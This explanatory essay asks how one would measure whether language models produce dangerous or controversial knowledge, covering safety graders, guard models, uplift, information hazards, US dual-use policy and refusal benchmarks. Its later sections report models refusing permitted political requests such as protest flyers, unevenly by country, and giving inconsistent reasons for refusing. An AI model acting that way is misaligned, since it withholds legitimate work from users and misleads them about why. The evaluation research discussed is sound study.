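# Can language models produce controversial or dangerous knowledge, and how would that be measured?

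## The question and four properties to keep apart

A language model is a computer system trained on a very large amount of text. It generates text in response to a user's written request, called a prompt. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. People use them to look up facts, explain technical subjects and draft plans. The training text comes from across the internet, so it includes material that could help someone do harm and material that people argue about. Can a language model produce controversial or dangerous knowledge, and how would anyone measure it?

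Many safety tests check only whether an output is "unsafe". *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) gives a typical grading instruction. A model judge (a language model that scores language model outputs) reads each response and ends its assessment with the single word "safe" or "unsafe". The instruction lists eight categories of unsafe content, including violence, personal data, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. A page of copied song lyrics and a working method for building a weapon can therefore receive the same label. If a newer model has a higher share of unsafe responses, that figure alone does not show whether the model gives more help with weapons or reproduces more song lyrics.

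The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the same eight headings for a guard model, a separate model that screens prompts and responses. It defines each heading, in some cases narrowly. For example, "politically sensitive topics" covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false claims that could deceive the public, not every contentious political statement. The Qwen team also found two-way labels inadequate because datasets and guard models follow different policies, so "unsafe" can mean different things in each. It added a middle grade, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is judged differently across applications. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for Arabic language models, also has a "controversial" grade, for responses that could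 be harmful or benign depending on the user's intent, the framing or the later use.

A middle grade is an improvement, but it is still on a single scale of harm, where "controversial" means "possibly harmful". In the ordinary sense of the word, a claim that economists sharply dispute is controversial even if nobody regards it as a possible weapon.

Broad categories are useful for deciding what a product should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's account of a safety-training method, sorts its safety-related prompts into illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive content. About two thirds are illicit, a category that ranges from general wrongdoing to biological and chemical weapons. A company may reasonably put all of these under one policy and accept that the boundary depends on judgment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes what counts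 as "helpful and safe" as extremely dependent on context and values. But it is a mistake to read a score built for such a policy as a measurement of what the model could teach an attacker.

### How a model produces text, and why it declines

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build this ability in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes a mistake. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text. In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and reward the outputs that people prefer.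 This turns it into an assistant that can hold a conversation. Developers also teach it to decline certain requests at this stage. Finally, they place the model inside a larger system with a chat window, perhaps web access, and often a filter that blocks harmful prompts or responses.

Developers can add safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, at any of these stages. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use the product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude need not act as the last line of defence because there are other safeguards. When a user receives no answer, the cause may therefore be the model's training or a filter around it.

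In either case, the missing answer is weak evidence about what the model could have produced. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), list situations in which the assistant should not fully comply "even when it's technically capable of doing so". The Qwen team needed examples of unsafe responses to train its guard model, but assistants trained for safety rarely gave any, so the team turned to base models. A model may also comply readily with a request that it cannot answer correctly. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates holding dangerous knowledge from imitating the tone of dangerous text.

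Models refuse for different reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals due to missing knowledge from refusals for safety, and compares how a model represents each internally. *RefusalBench* (2025) covers a third case, in which the model should decline because the documents it was given are unreliable, regardless of safety policy. An evaluator who counts every "I can't answer that" as caution will include some cases where the model doesn't know the answer.

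A response can be partly a refusal and partly an answer. OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for responses that stay within safety limits and still help the user, for example by suggesting a harmless alternative. Some responses mix the two by accident, sounding cautious while still containing usable detail. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) therefore uses a model judge to score separately whether the response refused, how specific and actionable any harmful content was, and how convincing or technically correct it was. A response that opens with a stern warning can then count as a refusal and still score above the minimum for harmful detail.

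### Three senses of "produce"

The word "produce" covers at least three activities, and the answer to the opening question depends on which one we mean.

A model can repeat a known fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, which is in any chemistry handbook. It then produces knowledge only in the sense that a librarian does by reading a page aloud. If the fact is hazardous, the model gives people another, perhaps quicker, way to find information that was already available.

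A model can also assemble scattered facts. If someone asks for a planting plan for a shaded garden with clay soil and late frosts, every fact in the plan may be in some book, even though no book contains the plan. The model has to choose the relevant facts, put them in order and fit them to the case. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to this ability. According to the paper, models can reproduce public information, but they may also reduce the time, skill, judgment or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing. A model can therefore contribute something even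 when all the information in its output is already on the internet.

In the most demanding sense, a model produces knowledge when it generates something that nobody knew before, such as the proof of an open conjecture. Readers can easily mistake new wording for new knowledge, because models produce new strings of words all the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that a model trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry can write new verse in that style. A discovery must be true and previously unknown, and a reader cannot establish either from the wording.

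Each activity requires different evidence. To show that a model repeats a hazardous fact, an evaluator needs to compare the fact it stated with a reference. A competent person must judge an assembled plan as a whole, because correct parts can add up to a plan that fails. A claimed discovery requires a proof or an experiment, and a search of what specialists had already found.

### Danger, controversy, correctness and novelty

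Four properties of an output take the place of the single word "unsafe".

Danger is how much easier an output makes it to cause serious harm. It is closely related to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Controversy is disagreement among informed people, or among the raters in a study, about whether an output is true or acceptable. Correctness is whether the output is true and would work. Novelty is whether the content is new to the user, to the public record or to specialists, and the term means little without specifying which.

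A few harmless examples show how far the four can come apart.

| Output | Danger | Controversy | Correctness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar warning against mixing two household cleaners | Concerns a real hazard | None | Correct | Old |
| A new theorem in pure mathematics, with a valid proof | None | None | Correct | New, even to specialists |
| The claim that higher taxes on the wealthy discourage investment | Enables no attack | High | Disputed | Old |
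| Confident but wrong instructions for something harmful | Sounds dangerous, but would not work | None among people who know the subject | Wrong | No new knowledge, whatever the wording |

Anthropic discusses a case similar to that of the cleaners, in which a user asks which common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas. Anthropic imagines a thousand different people sending that message. Most of them are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and Claude can probably tell them what to keep apart and why. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant if the user asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. The two requests share a subject but differ in the amount of operational detail and in the purpose their wording suggests, so a grader who looks only at the topic will misjudge the danger of at least one of the answers.

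The tax claim comes from an example in the *Model Spec*, where a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer presents the case from revenue and fairness alongside the objection that higher taxes could discourage investment. OpenAI makes this kind of balance a default, which users and developers can change, but its ban on providing information hazards is a fixed rule that neither can override. Anthropic similarly makes refusing to help create biological weapons a hard constraint, while offering balanced perspectives on controversial topics is a default that a business using Claude can switch off. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* defends the looser treatment of disputed matters by arguing that people should be free to explore and debate ideas, however controversial. Both companies' rules therefore already separate danger from controversy, which the one-word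 graders do not. The separation is imperfect, since OpenAI's fixed rules also protect song lyrics and private telephone numbers.

A riddle can safely illustrate how wrong instructions can look convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints one about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. One model wrongly answered "a sugar cube", with a fluent explanation that covered every line, including the high shelf on which people supposedly keep sugar. A system that worked through the problem in explicit steps answered "coffee beans". A comparable failure on a hazardous subject would alarm a reader and might well be labelled "unsafe", but it would give an attacker a method that does not work.

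This row also shows that the four properties are not fully independent. Dangerous knowledge has to be correct, because false instructions are not knowledge of how to do anything. But false outputs can still hurt people. Among the risks that OpenAI lists are "execution errors", such as a wrong medication dose, which it distinguishes from harmful instructions that a model follows. Better accuracy would reduce the harm from such errors but could increase the harm from attacks planned with a model's help, and a test that adds the two together would not show this tradeoff.

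### Uplift depends on who is using the model

Uplift is a fifth quantity, and it cannot be determined by reading the output alone. It is the difference that access to a model makes to what a person can do, compared with a baseline of what the same person could do without it, usually with ordinary internet search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "uplift studies" as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. A paragraph of chemistry may add nothing for a professional chemist who already knows it or a reader who cannot follow it, while saving a chemistry student several days of work.

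In its example about household chemicals, Anthropic argues partly that telling a malicious user which ones not to combine is "not much of an uplift" because the information is freely available. It accordingly lists the severity of a possible harm separately from the counterfactual impact of the model's help, and a request can score high on one and low on the other.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that showing a model can produce harmful outputs is not enough to establish uplift. Evaluators also have to specify who the users are, what information they would have without the model, which attacks the test covers, how to score the results, and how large an effect must be to count as material.

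A worse answer can help the user more. For example, a cyclist might ask two models how to change a bicycle tyre. The first gives flawless instructions, but the cyclist could have found an equally good video with a search engine, and the tyre takes just as long to change either way. The second gives a mediocre answer that mentions the name of a tool the cyclist had never heard of, and the cyclist uses that name to find the right page and finishes an hour sooner. A grader who read only the text would prefer the first answer, although only the second made a difference to what the cyclist could do.

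## What makes knowledge dangerous

The idea that some knowledge is dangerous is far older than language models. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk posed by the dissemination or "potential dissemination" of true information that can do harm or help someone do it.

This definition is very wide. A hazard is a risk, so information can be hazardous even if nobody ever misuses it, such as a secret that might leak. The harm can come through somebody who uses the information, as when a burglar learns where a family keeps its money. It can also come from the learning itself, as when a dying woman hears that her son has been killed. Even tiny harms count, since Bostrom's catalogue includes the spoiled ending of a film as well as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. He does not weigh these harms against the benefits of the same information, so a fact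 can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

Bostrom leaves out false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a cancer-causing drug is safe may take it. Bostrom challenges the common presumption in favour of discovering and spreading the truth.

### How an answer can carry a hazard

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the form in which information is transmitted. Four of these forms matter most for language model outputs.

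A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint or, on a smaller scale, the combination of a safe. A model that repeats a combination from its training text adds no new fact, but it passes the combination to one more person. To create a new data hazard, the model would have to generate new data that happened to be right.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Rivals who see only that something is possible still learn that their effort will not be wasted. The wheeled suitcase is a harmless equivalent, since any manufacturer who saw one could make another without the drawings. A model could create an idea hazard by connecting two old facts that nobody had thought to connect.

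An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already known. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search among countless possible ways to do harm, so anyone who picks out the most potent few shortens the search. A model can do this without supplying a new fact. If a user asks which of twenty published methods works best and the model ranks them correctly, the user no longer has to search through them.

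A template hazard comes from an example that people can imitate. Bostrom's examples include a bad role model and a firm's internal processes, which a competitor might copy. A restaurant owner, for instance, might study how a rival organises its kitchen. Language models produce templates easily because they can write a complete letter, schedule or project plan. The arrangement can save the user a good deal of work even when every sentence is commonplace.

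An evaluator who searches a model's answers only for secrets will therefore miss most of these routes. But the typology doesn't show how much a particular ranking or template contributes, and Bostrom says he is cataloguing harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are. Taken literally, the attention hazard also covers much safety work. Bostrom notes that the better defenders focus their discussion on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker.

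### Forbidden knowledge

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) starts from the older notion of forbidden knowledge, which it traces to the biblical story of Eve and the tree of knowledge. This is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. They may forbid it because of its nature, mostly in religious settings; because they object to the methods needed to gain it, such as unethical experiments on humans; or because they fear the consequences of making it public.

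The same answer can be objectionable on one of these grounds and not on another. Suppose doctors once learned something useful about hypothermia by mistreating prisoners. A model that repeats the finding might help a rescue team and endanger nobody, but many readers would still object to its using the finding because of how it was obtained. Only the third ground, consequences, corresponds to danger, and Hagendorff limits his analysis to it.

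"Forbidden" also expresses a decision that people should not have the knowledge, whereas "hazard" describes a risk. Hagendorff accepts that nobody can make this decision for all times and cultures. In his view, the social environment determines what should stay private, not the knowledge itself. He proposes assessing factors such as how large the harm could be, how soon it could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge and how much skill they need.

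He also grades the availability of a machine learning technique on a scale from a bare idea, through a detailed paper and source code, to a ready-made product. The less a researcher shares, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the work. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this scale allows two descriptions of the same technique to differ in how dangerous they are.

### Dual-use research in United States policy

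Officials need a definition they can apply to a research proposal. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines "dual use research" as legitimate research whose results people can use for good or harm. Much of biology fits that description, so the policy also defines a narrower class, "dual use research of concern". This is life sciences research that, "based on current understanding", experts can reasonably expect to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The misuse must pose a significant threat, with potential consequences for public health and safety, agriculture, the environment, military equipment or national security.

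This wording excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and basic findings that would need major further work before anyone could misuse them. The policy's oversight covered only projects that also involved an agent or toxin on a specified list and were likely to produce one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a disease spread more easily.

That policy took effect on 6 May 2025 and is no longer in force. A 2025 executive order required the government to replace it, and the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work on a biological agent that aims at, reaches or carries a substantial risk of reaching any of seven outcomes, and that could have "significant negative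 societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. The policy contains no new definition of dual-use research of concern. The government describes the change as a move from lists to an assessment of risk.

The new rules are not yet fully in effect. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives federal agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to publish guidance. Projects that NIH has already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until it sets its own requirements.

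The replacement also changes the role of information in the definition. The 2024 definition depended on what somebody could do with the knowledge a project provides, while the 2026 definition depends mainly on what the project does to an organism. Information appears later, as one possible kind of damage: the significant negative consequences "could include an information hazard", which the policy does not define.

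Neither text treats a chatbot's answer as research. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of such work. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not outright ban its use in hazardous biological projects. American policy therefore offers useful wording for defining dangerous knowledge, but no ready-made test for a language model.

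### Hard cases

The definitions give different results for awkward examples. The table leaves out dangerous gain-of-function research because a statement cannot qualify as research with a biological agent.

| Case | Information hazard | Knowledge forbidden for its consequences | Dual-use research of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| False advice that injures the person who follows it | Out, because it is false | Out, because it is not knowledge | Out, because the harm is an accident and not a misuse |
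| A fact that thousands of professionals use every day | In, if someone could misuse it | Depends on who lacks it and what they could do with it | Out, because no new research provides it |
| A true finding that draws attention to a weakness | In | In, if the likely harm is serious enough | In only if it comes from life sciences research and the threat is significant |
| Facts that are harmless singly and hazardous together | In, once someone combines them | In, if the combination has serious consequences | In, if a project provides the missing piece and the threat is significant |

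Bostrom counts an accurate report of false advice as an information hazard if it can cause harm. He imagines a man, Bob, who believes every word of a certain scripture but does not know that it tells him to drink sea water. A statement of what the scripture says is true, and hearing it could injure Bob. The same would hold for a language model that accurately quotes a harmful remedy from an old herbal to someone who trusts the book. If the model recommended the remedy in its own words, the patient would be just as ill, but the hazard would fall outside the definition because the statement would be false. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether "correct" refers to the quotation or to the remedy. For measuring help to an attacker, it has to refer to the remedy, because quoting a method accurately doesn't help the attacker if the method doesn't work.

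An example of the professional fact is a locksmith's knowledge of how to open a common front-door lock without its key. Bostrom's definition covers this knowledge, along with much else that people learn in vocational training. As with the paragraph of chemistry discussed earlier, its effect depends on who hears it, so labeling the fact alone cannot capture that effect.

Hagendorff discusses a real example of a finding that exposes a weakness, a 2018 study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang used neural networks to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They wrote that their findings exposed a threat to the privacy and safety of gay men and women, and argued that withholding the findings could keep people from protecting themselves and lawmakers from acting. The study drew heavy criticism. John Leuner later repeated it and, according to Hagendorff, confirmed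 the findings, but did not disclose the source of his data. Hagendorff wanted more caution about publishing such work. All of them agreed that the knowledge was hazardous, but they disagreed about whether publication would protect more people than it exposed, which none of the definitions settles.

Information can also be dangerous only in combination. A dozen friends may each know a family's address, the dates of its holiday and the hiding place of its spare key. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they are enough to plan a burglary. Under the U.S. Government's 2024 policy, reviewers judge a result "based on current understanding", which partly addresses this problem because they must consider what people already know. But this places all the responsibility on whoever provides the last piece. A language model can combine pieces that are all already known, so a grader who checks its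 answer one sentence at a time could pass every sentence of a dangerous answer.

### Does the danger lie in information at all?

Some people would reject the whole exercise, on the ground that people and equipment are dangerous and information is not. Their argument has four steps:

1. Information does nothing by itself. A manual on a shelf hurts nobody until a person decides to use it.
2. That person also needs means, such as materials, equipment, money and practical skill.
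3. Anyone who has both the intention and the means can find the necessary information somewhere.
4. Restricting information therefore prevents very little harm, and a society that wants to be safe should watch people and control materials.

The first step is true, and Bostrom's definition allows for it by including information that may "enable some agent" to cause harm. But it is also true of guns, which most countries still control. Hagendorff makes a similar comparison with gun control when he asks whether some software and information need regulation. He also assumes that some people will always have malicious aims. If so, the amount of harm depends on what those people can do, which depends partly on the information they have.

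The second step is also true, but it supports the opposite conclusion equally well. An attempt that needs several inputs fails if any one of them is missing. Suppose that a hundred people want to rob a safe, five of them can get into the room, and none of them knows the combination. Publishing the combination raises the number who can open the safe from none to five. If instead all hundred already knew the combination but none could get into the room, publishing the same combination would change nothing, because the missing input would be access to the room.

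Information and means are also harder to separate than the argument assumes. A computer program is both a set of instructions and a tool. Hagendorff describes "deskilling", in which ready-made software and how-to manuals reduce the expertise a user needs. People can also use information to find equipment or to manage with less of it. Controlling materials is still worthwhile, but what people know affects how well the controls work.

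The objection therefore depends on its third step, a factual claim that will be true of some people and false of others. The idea of a fission bomb helped developers who were prepared to use it and was of no practical use to anyone else. Between experts who need no help and beginners who could not use it, there may be people who lack only one piece of information. The objection is right that danger is not a fixed property of a sentence, but it is wrong to conclude, without evidence about particular kinds of people, that information is never what an attacker is missing.

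### The cost of keeping knowledge closed

Information can meet a strict definition of dangerous and still be worth sharing. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be so large that societies produce and spread too little of it, even with the hazards taken into account. Ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge. When the harm comes from knowing only part of the truth, providing the rest may be the remedy.

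Bostrom is also suspicious of those who restrict information, since such limits have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders see publication as a threat to national security partly because their power comes from access to secrets. Kantrowitz believed that openness in peacetime would even make a country militarily stronger. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to the information. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher tried to ban Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", and it became a bestseller.

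Hagendorff favours more restriction than this, but he also lists the side effects. Legal rules can stifle innovation, mandatory reporting can drive research into secrecy, and export controls can create black markets. Central control over access can also concentrate power in a few organisations. For example, one company can decide what millions of people may ask its language model about.

Supporters of openness often add that if one researcher withholds a result, another will publish it. Hagendorff replies that one researcher's restraint can encourage others to hold back, and that major innovations are not inevitable. Work can also be released in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four steps of increasing size between February and November, because it feared that the full version would make disinformation cheaper to produce. It reported "minimal evidence of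 misuse" during the release. Hagendorff doubted this finding because the monitoring could mostly detect public plans and current cases, and would miss people who kept their plans private or waited.

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy has revived the dispute in biology. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease and biosafety experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against biological weapons. It is less than three months old, so there has been little time to see whether the warnings are right.

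Bostrom suggests that the strongest case for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and every convenient exception could weaken them. Someone who accepts this argument can agree that an answer is dangerous and still think a model should give it. A measurement of danger should therefore not include a judgment about whether to publish.

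### What a usable definition has to specify

Before testing whether a model's answer makes serious harm easier to cause, an evaluator has to fill in four details of the definition.

A testable definition of dangerous knowledge must specify the actor, such as "a person with no locksmith's training and an ordinary set of tools." The phrase "a bad actor" is too broad to test because it covers both beginners and master locksmiths. The definition must also specify the harm, since an answer that helps with burglary may be useless for fraud. It also needs a minimum severity, or it will include film spoilers along with weapons. The 2024 policy sets that minimum by requiring a significant threat, though reviewers still have to judge what is significant.

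The last detail is how the information would help the actor cause harm. The answer might provide missing data, suggest an idea, identify the best of many known options or arrange familiar facts into a workable plan. The evaluator has to say which of these it does and what would have stopped the actor without it.

The claim "This explanation of locks is dangerous" meets none of these requirements. A testable version is that the explanation enables an untrained person to open a common front-door lock within an hour, that the same person could not do so using a search engine instead, and that this ability is enough to let a burglar into most of the houses on a street. Each part could turn out to be false. The lock might not open, the search engine might work just as well, or most of the houses might have a different lock.

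## What makes an output controversial

An output can be dangerous without being controversial. For example, an explanation of how to open a lock can meet that test for danger even if nobody disputes it. The word "controversial" covers three different situations.

### Three meanings of the word

An output can be controversial because experts dispute whether it is true. Economists, for example, disagree about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so a model that presents one view as settled will draw well-informed criticism, though none of these views would help anyone carry out an attack.

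The public may disagree about whether something should be said even when its truth is not at issue. A joke about a recent plane crash makes no factual claim for experts to check and does not help anyone cause a crash, but some listeners find such jokes cruel and others find them a relief.

An output can also be controversial because an authority forbids its topic. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer to use in protests against the King of Thailand. The model declined and cited lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult royalty. Any danger to the person handing out the flyer would come from the police. A similar flyer about King Charles III would be legal in London.

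Specialists may disagree about a claim, the public may disagree about it, or a government may restrict it, and these often happen separately. Historians do not dispute that the Chinese army crushed the 1989 protests in Beijing, but the Chinese government censors the subject. An evaluator who calls an output controversial therefore has to say whether the evidence is a survey of specialists, a survey of the public or a law.

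### Measuring disagreement

Suppose ten people rate two outputs on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). All ten give the first output a 3. For the second, five people give a 1 and five give a 5. Both outputs average 3, so the average doesn't show that the raters disagree about the second.

Variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, captures this difference. The first output's ratings all equal the mean, so its variance is 0. The second output's ratings are all 2 points from the mean, so its variance is 4, the highest possible on this scale.

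| Ratings from ten people | Average | Variance | Share giving a 1 or a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 3s | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Two each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Five 1s and five 5s | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The middle row shows why variance needs interpretation. Ratings scattered across the whole scale may mean that the question was vague or that people were guessing. An evaluator can ask the same people again a week later, since those who guessed are more likely to change their answers than those with firm views. The evaluator can also compare groups. If nearly all the 1s come from one country and nearly all the 5s from another, guessing is an unlikely explanation.

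These checks are possible only if the dataset keeps each person's rating. Averaging the ratings loses this information, and so does a majority vote, which gives an output that six of ten people call unsafe the same label as one that all ten call unsafe.

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement across a whole dataset. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. When pairs of reviewers at the Oversight Board judged whether models had refused a request, their alpha was 0.964. People can evidently agree on whether a model refused, even when they would disagree on whether it should have. But a dataset can have a high alpha even if a few outputs split the raters, so the variance of each output's ratings is still needed.

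### The "controversial" label in safety classifiers

Most safety classifiers output only "safe" or "unsafe", so they cannot record that people disagree about an output. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a middle grade, but the Qwen team did not obtain it by counting disagreements among people.

The team had few controversial examples in its human-labelled or machine-made data, so it split the training data in half. It trained two classifiers on each half, one strict and one loose, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data. The team marked an example "controversial" when the strict and loose classifiers disagreed, and later used a larger model to help correct errors. The label therefore identifies cases near the boundary of one company's safety policy. An output that divides the public would not receive the label if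 both classifiers agreed on it.

The label still improved the results on several datasets. Results are given as F1 scores, which run up to 100 and combine the share of unsafe items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On ToxicChat, a dataset with permissive standards, a mid-sized classifier scored 71.1 without the label. With the label, it scored 80.9 when controversial cases counted as safe and 66.2 when they counted as unsafe. On the stricter Aegis dataset, the score rose from 86.1 to 90.9 when controversial cases counted as unsafe and fell to 75.3 when they counted as safe. These gains depend on choosing the better setting for each dataset, as the team also does in its headline averages, so they overstate what a user would get from one fixed setting.

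What counts as harmful depends heavily on who writes the policy. On a Chinese translation of ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 68.0 in its strict setting, and WildGuard, a guard model from another developer, scored 65.6. On a Chinese-language test of politically sensitive content that the Qwen team built itself, Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 and WildGuard 17.8. The gap appears only on politics, so weak Chinese cannot explain it. More likely, WildGuard's developers never set out to flag much of what the Qwen team counts as harmful.

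Other researchers do not always keep "controversial" as a separate grade. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a competing safety filter, counts every "controversial" label from Qwen3Guard as "unsafe" in its comparison.

### What a refusal rate measures

A model's refusals don't reliably show which outputs are dangerous or disputed, because developers can change how often a model refuses while barely changing what it knows. The Qwen team trained a small model by rewarding it only for outputs that Qwen3Guard graded safe. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Its score on a mathematics test went from 19.1 to 19.5, and its score on a test of expert knowledge went from 41.7 to 42.0.

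*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mapped the topics that several models refuse to discuss. The models behaved similarly on illegal activities but very differently on politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused a range of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including human rights and the status of Taiwan, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about them. DeepSeek's model is a further-trained version of the Llama model, so later training explains the difference better than missing knowledge does.

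Some refusals may be accidental. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a version of DeepSeek's model that it described as free of this censorship. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed copy of this version refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the uncompressed copy would discuss. They could not generally tell whether developers had trained a refusal deliberately or it had emerged by accident. A refusal rate therefore reflects what a developer's system refuses to discuss, which may be more than the developer intended.

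*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) put 512 prompts to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 refused 20%, GPT-3.5-turbo refused 10%, and Mistral attempted them all. About 86% of the prompts concerned controlled substances, including ordinary pharmaceuticals, so the results are weak evidence about science in general. In the examples that the researchers checked by web search, public government databases offered more detail than the models. A model's refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether its answers would be correct or add anything to what is already public.

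Those models are now old, but newer ones vary even more. In May 2026, researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence published a biology benchmark called *RefusalBench*, which is different from the 2025 test of unreliable documents with the same name. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same while the biological target changes from harmless to high-risk. Across 19 models given the same prompts, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

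To test whether models refused riskier requests more often, the researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless requests from its rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 0, the same as one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap, about 79 percentage points, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals.

The riskiest requests in the main test kept a legitimate research purpose, and the researchers assigned risk levels from official lists and database labels. A large gap on this improved measure shows that a model's refusals track those classifications, not that the refused answers would have helped an attacker. The researchers therefore added 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim. Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused these every time, while Mistral Large 3 refused about 1% of the time.

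A model's settings can affect how often it refuses contentious requests as much as its maker does. SpeechMap, an open research project that asks models to write contentious speech, scored Grok 4.20 at 98.2% when the model reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it did not. The second score was lower because the model refused much more often without reasoning, although the requests were equally controversial in both modes.

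### Testing political even-handedness

A model is even-handed if it treats comparable political requests alike. The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 by sending ten commercial models the same requests with only the country and the target changed. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests named four targets in each place, such as a leader or a ruling party.

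The seven requests included a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion on whether to support the target. Repeating each request five times produced 13,524 usable responses. Automated classifiers labelled the refusals, and their labels matched human reviewers' labels 97% of the time on a separate sample.

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the Thai king or China's leader. Some models gave a general rule against criticising named leaders as their reason for refusing, then criticised other named leaders. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

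Even-handedness is hard to define for the opinion requests. The Board asked for a plain yes or no and counted a balanced answer without one as a refusal, but that answer would be correct under OpenAI's default rule on contested politics. This problem doesn't affect the 14% and 34% figures because they come only from flyers and limericks.

The Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026) shows that models largely refused to satirise or justify violence whatever the country's speech laws. The gap in refusals to criticise is therefore unlikely to come from models refusing more requests of every kind about the restrictive countries.

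This does not establish that speech laws cause the gap, because the Board used a small set of English prompts and could not separate deliberate restrictions from patterns in the training data. The earlier *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) concludes instead that each model's refusals were broadly consistent across countries, though it tested older models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, with different prompts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares political refusals with refusals on other subjects, to account for models that refuse often in general. It finds only limited support for a distinctive pattern among Chinese-developed models as a group, but their refusals did depend on China's domestic political context.

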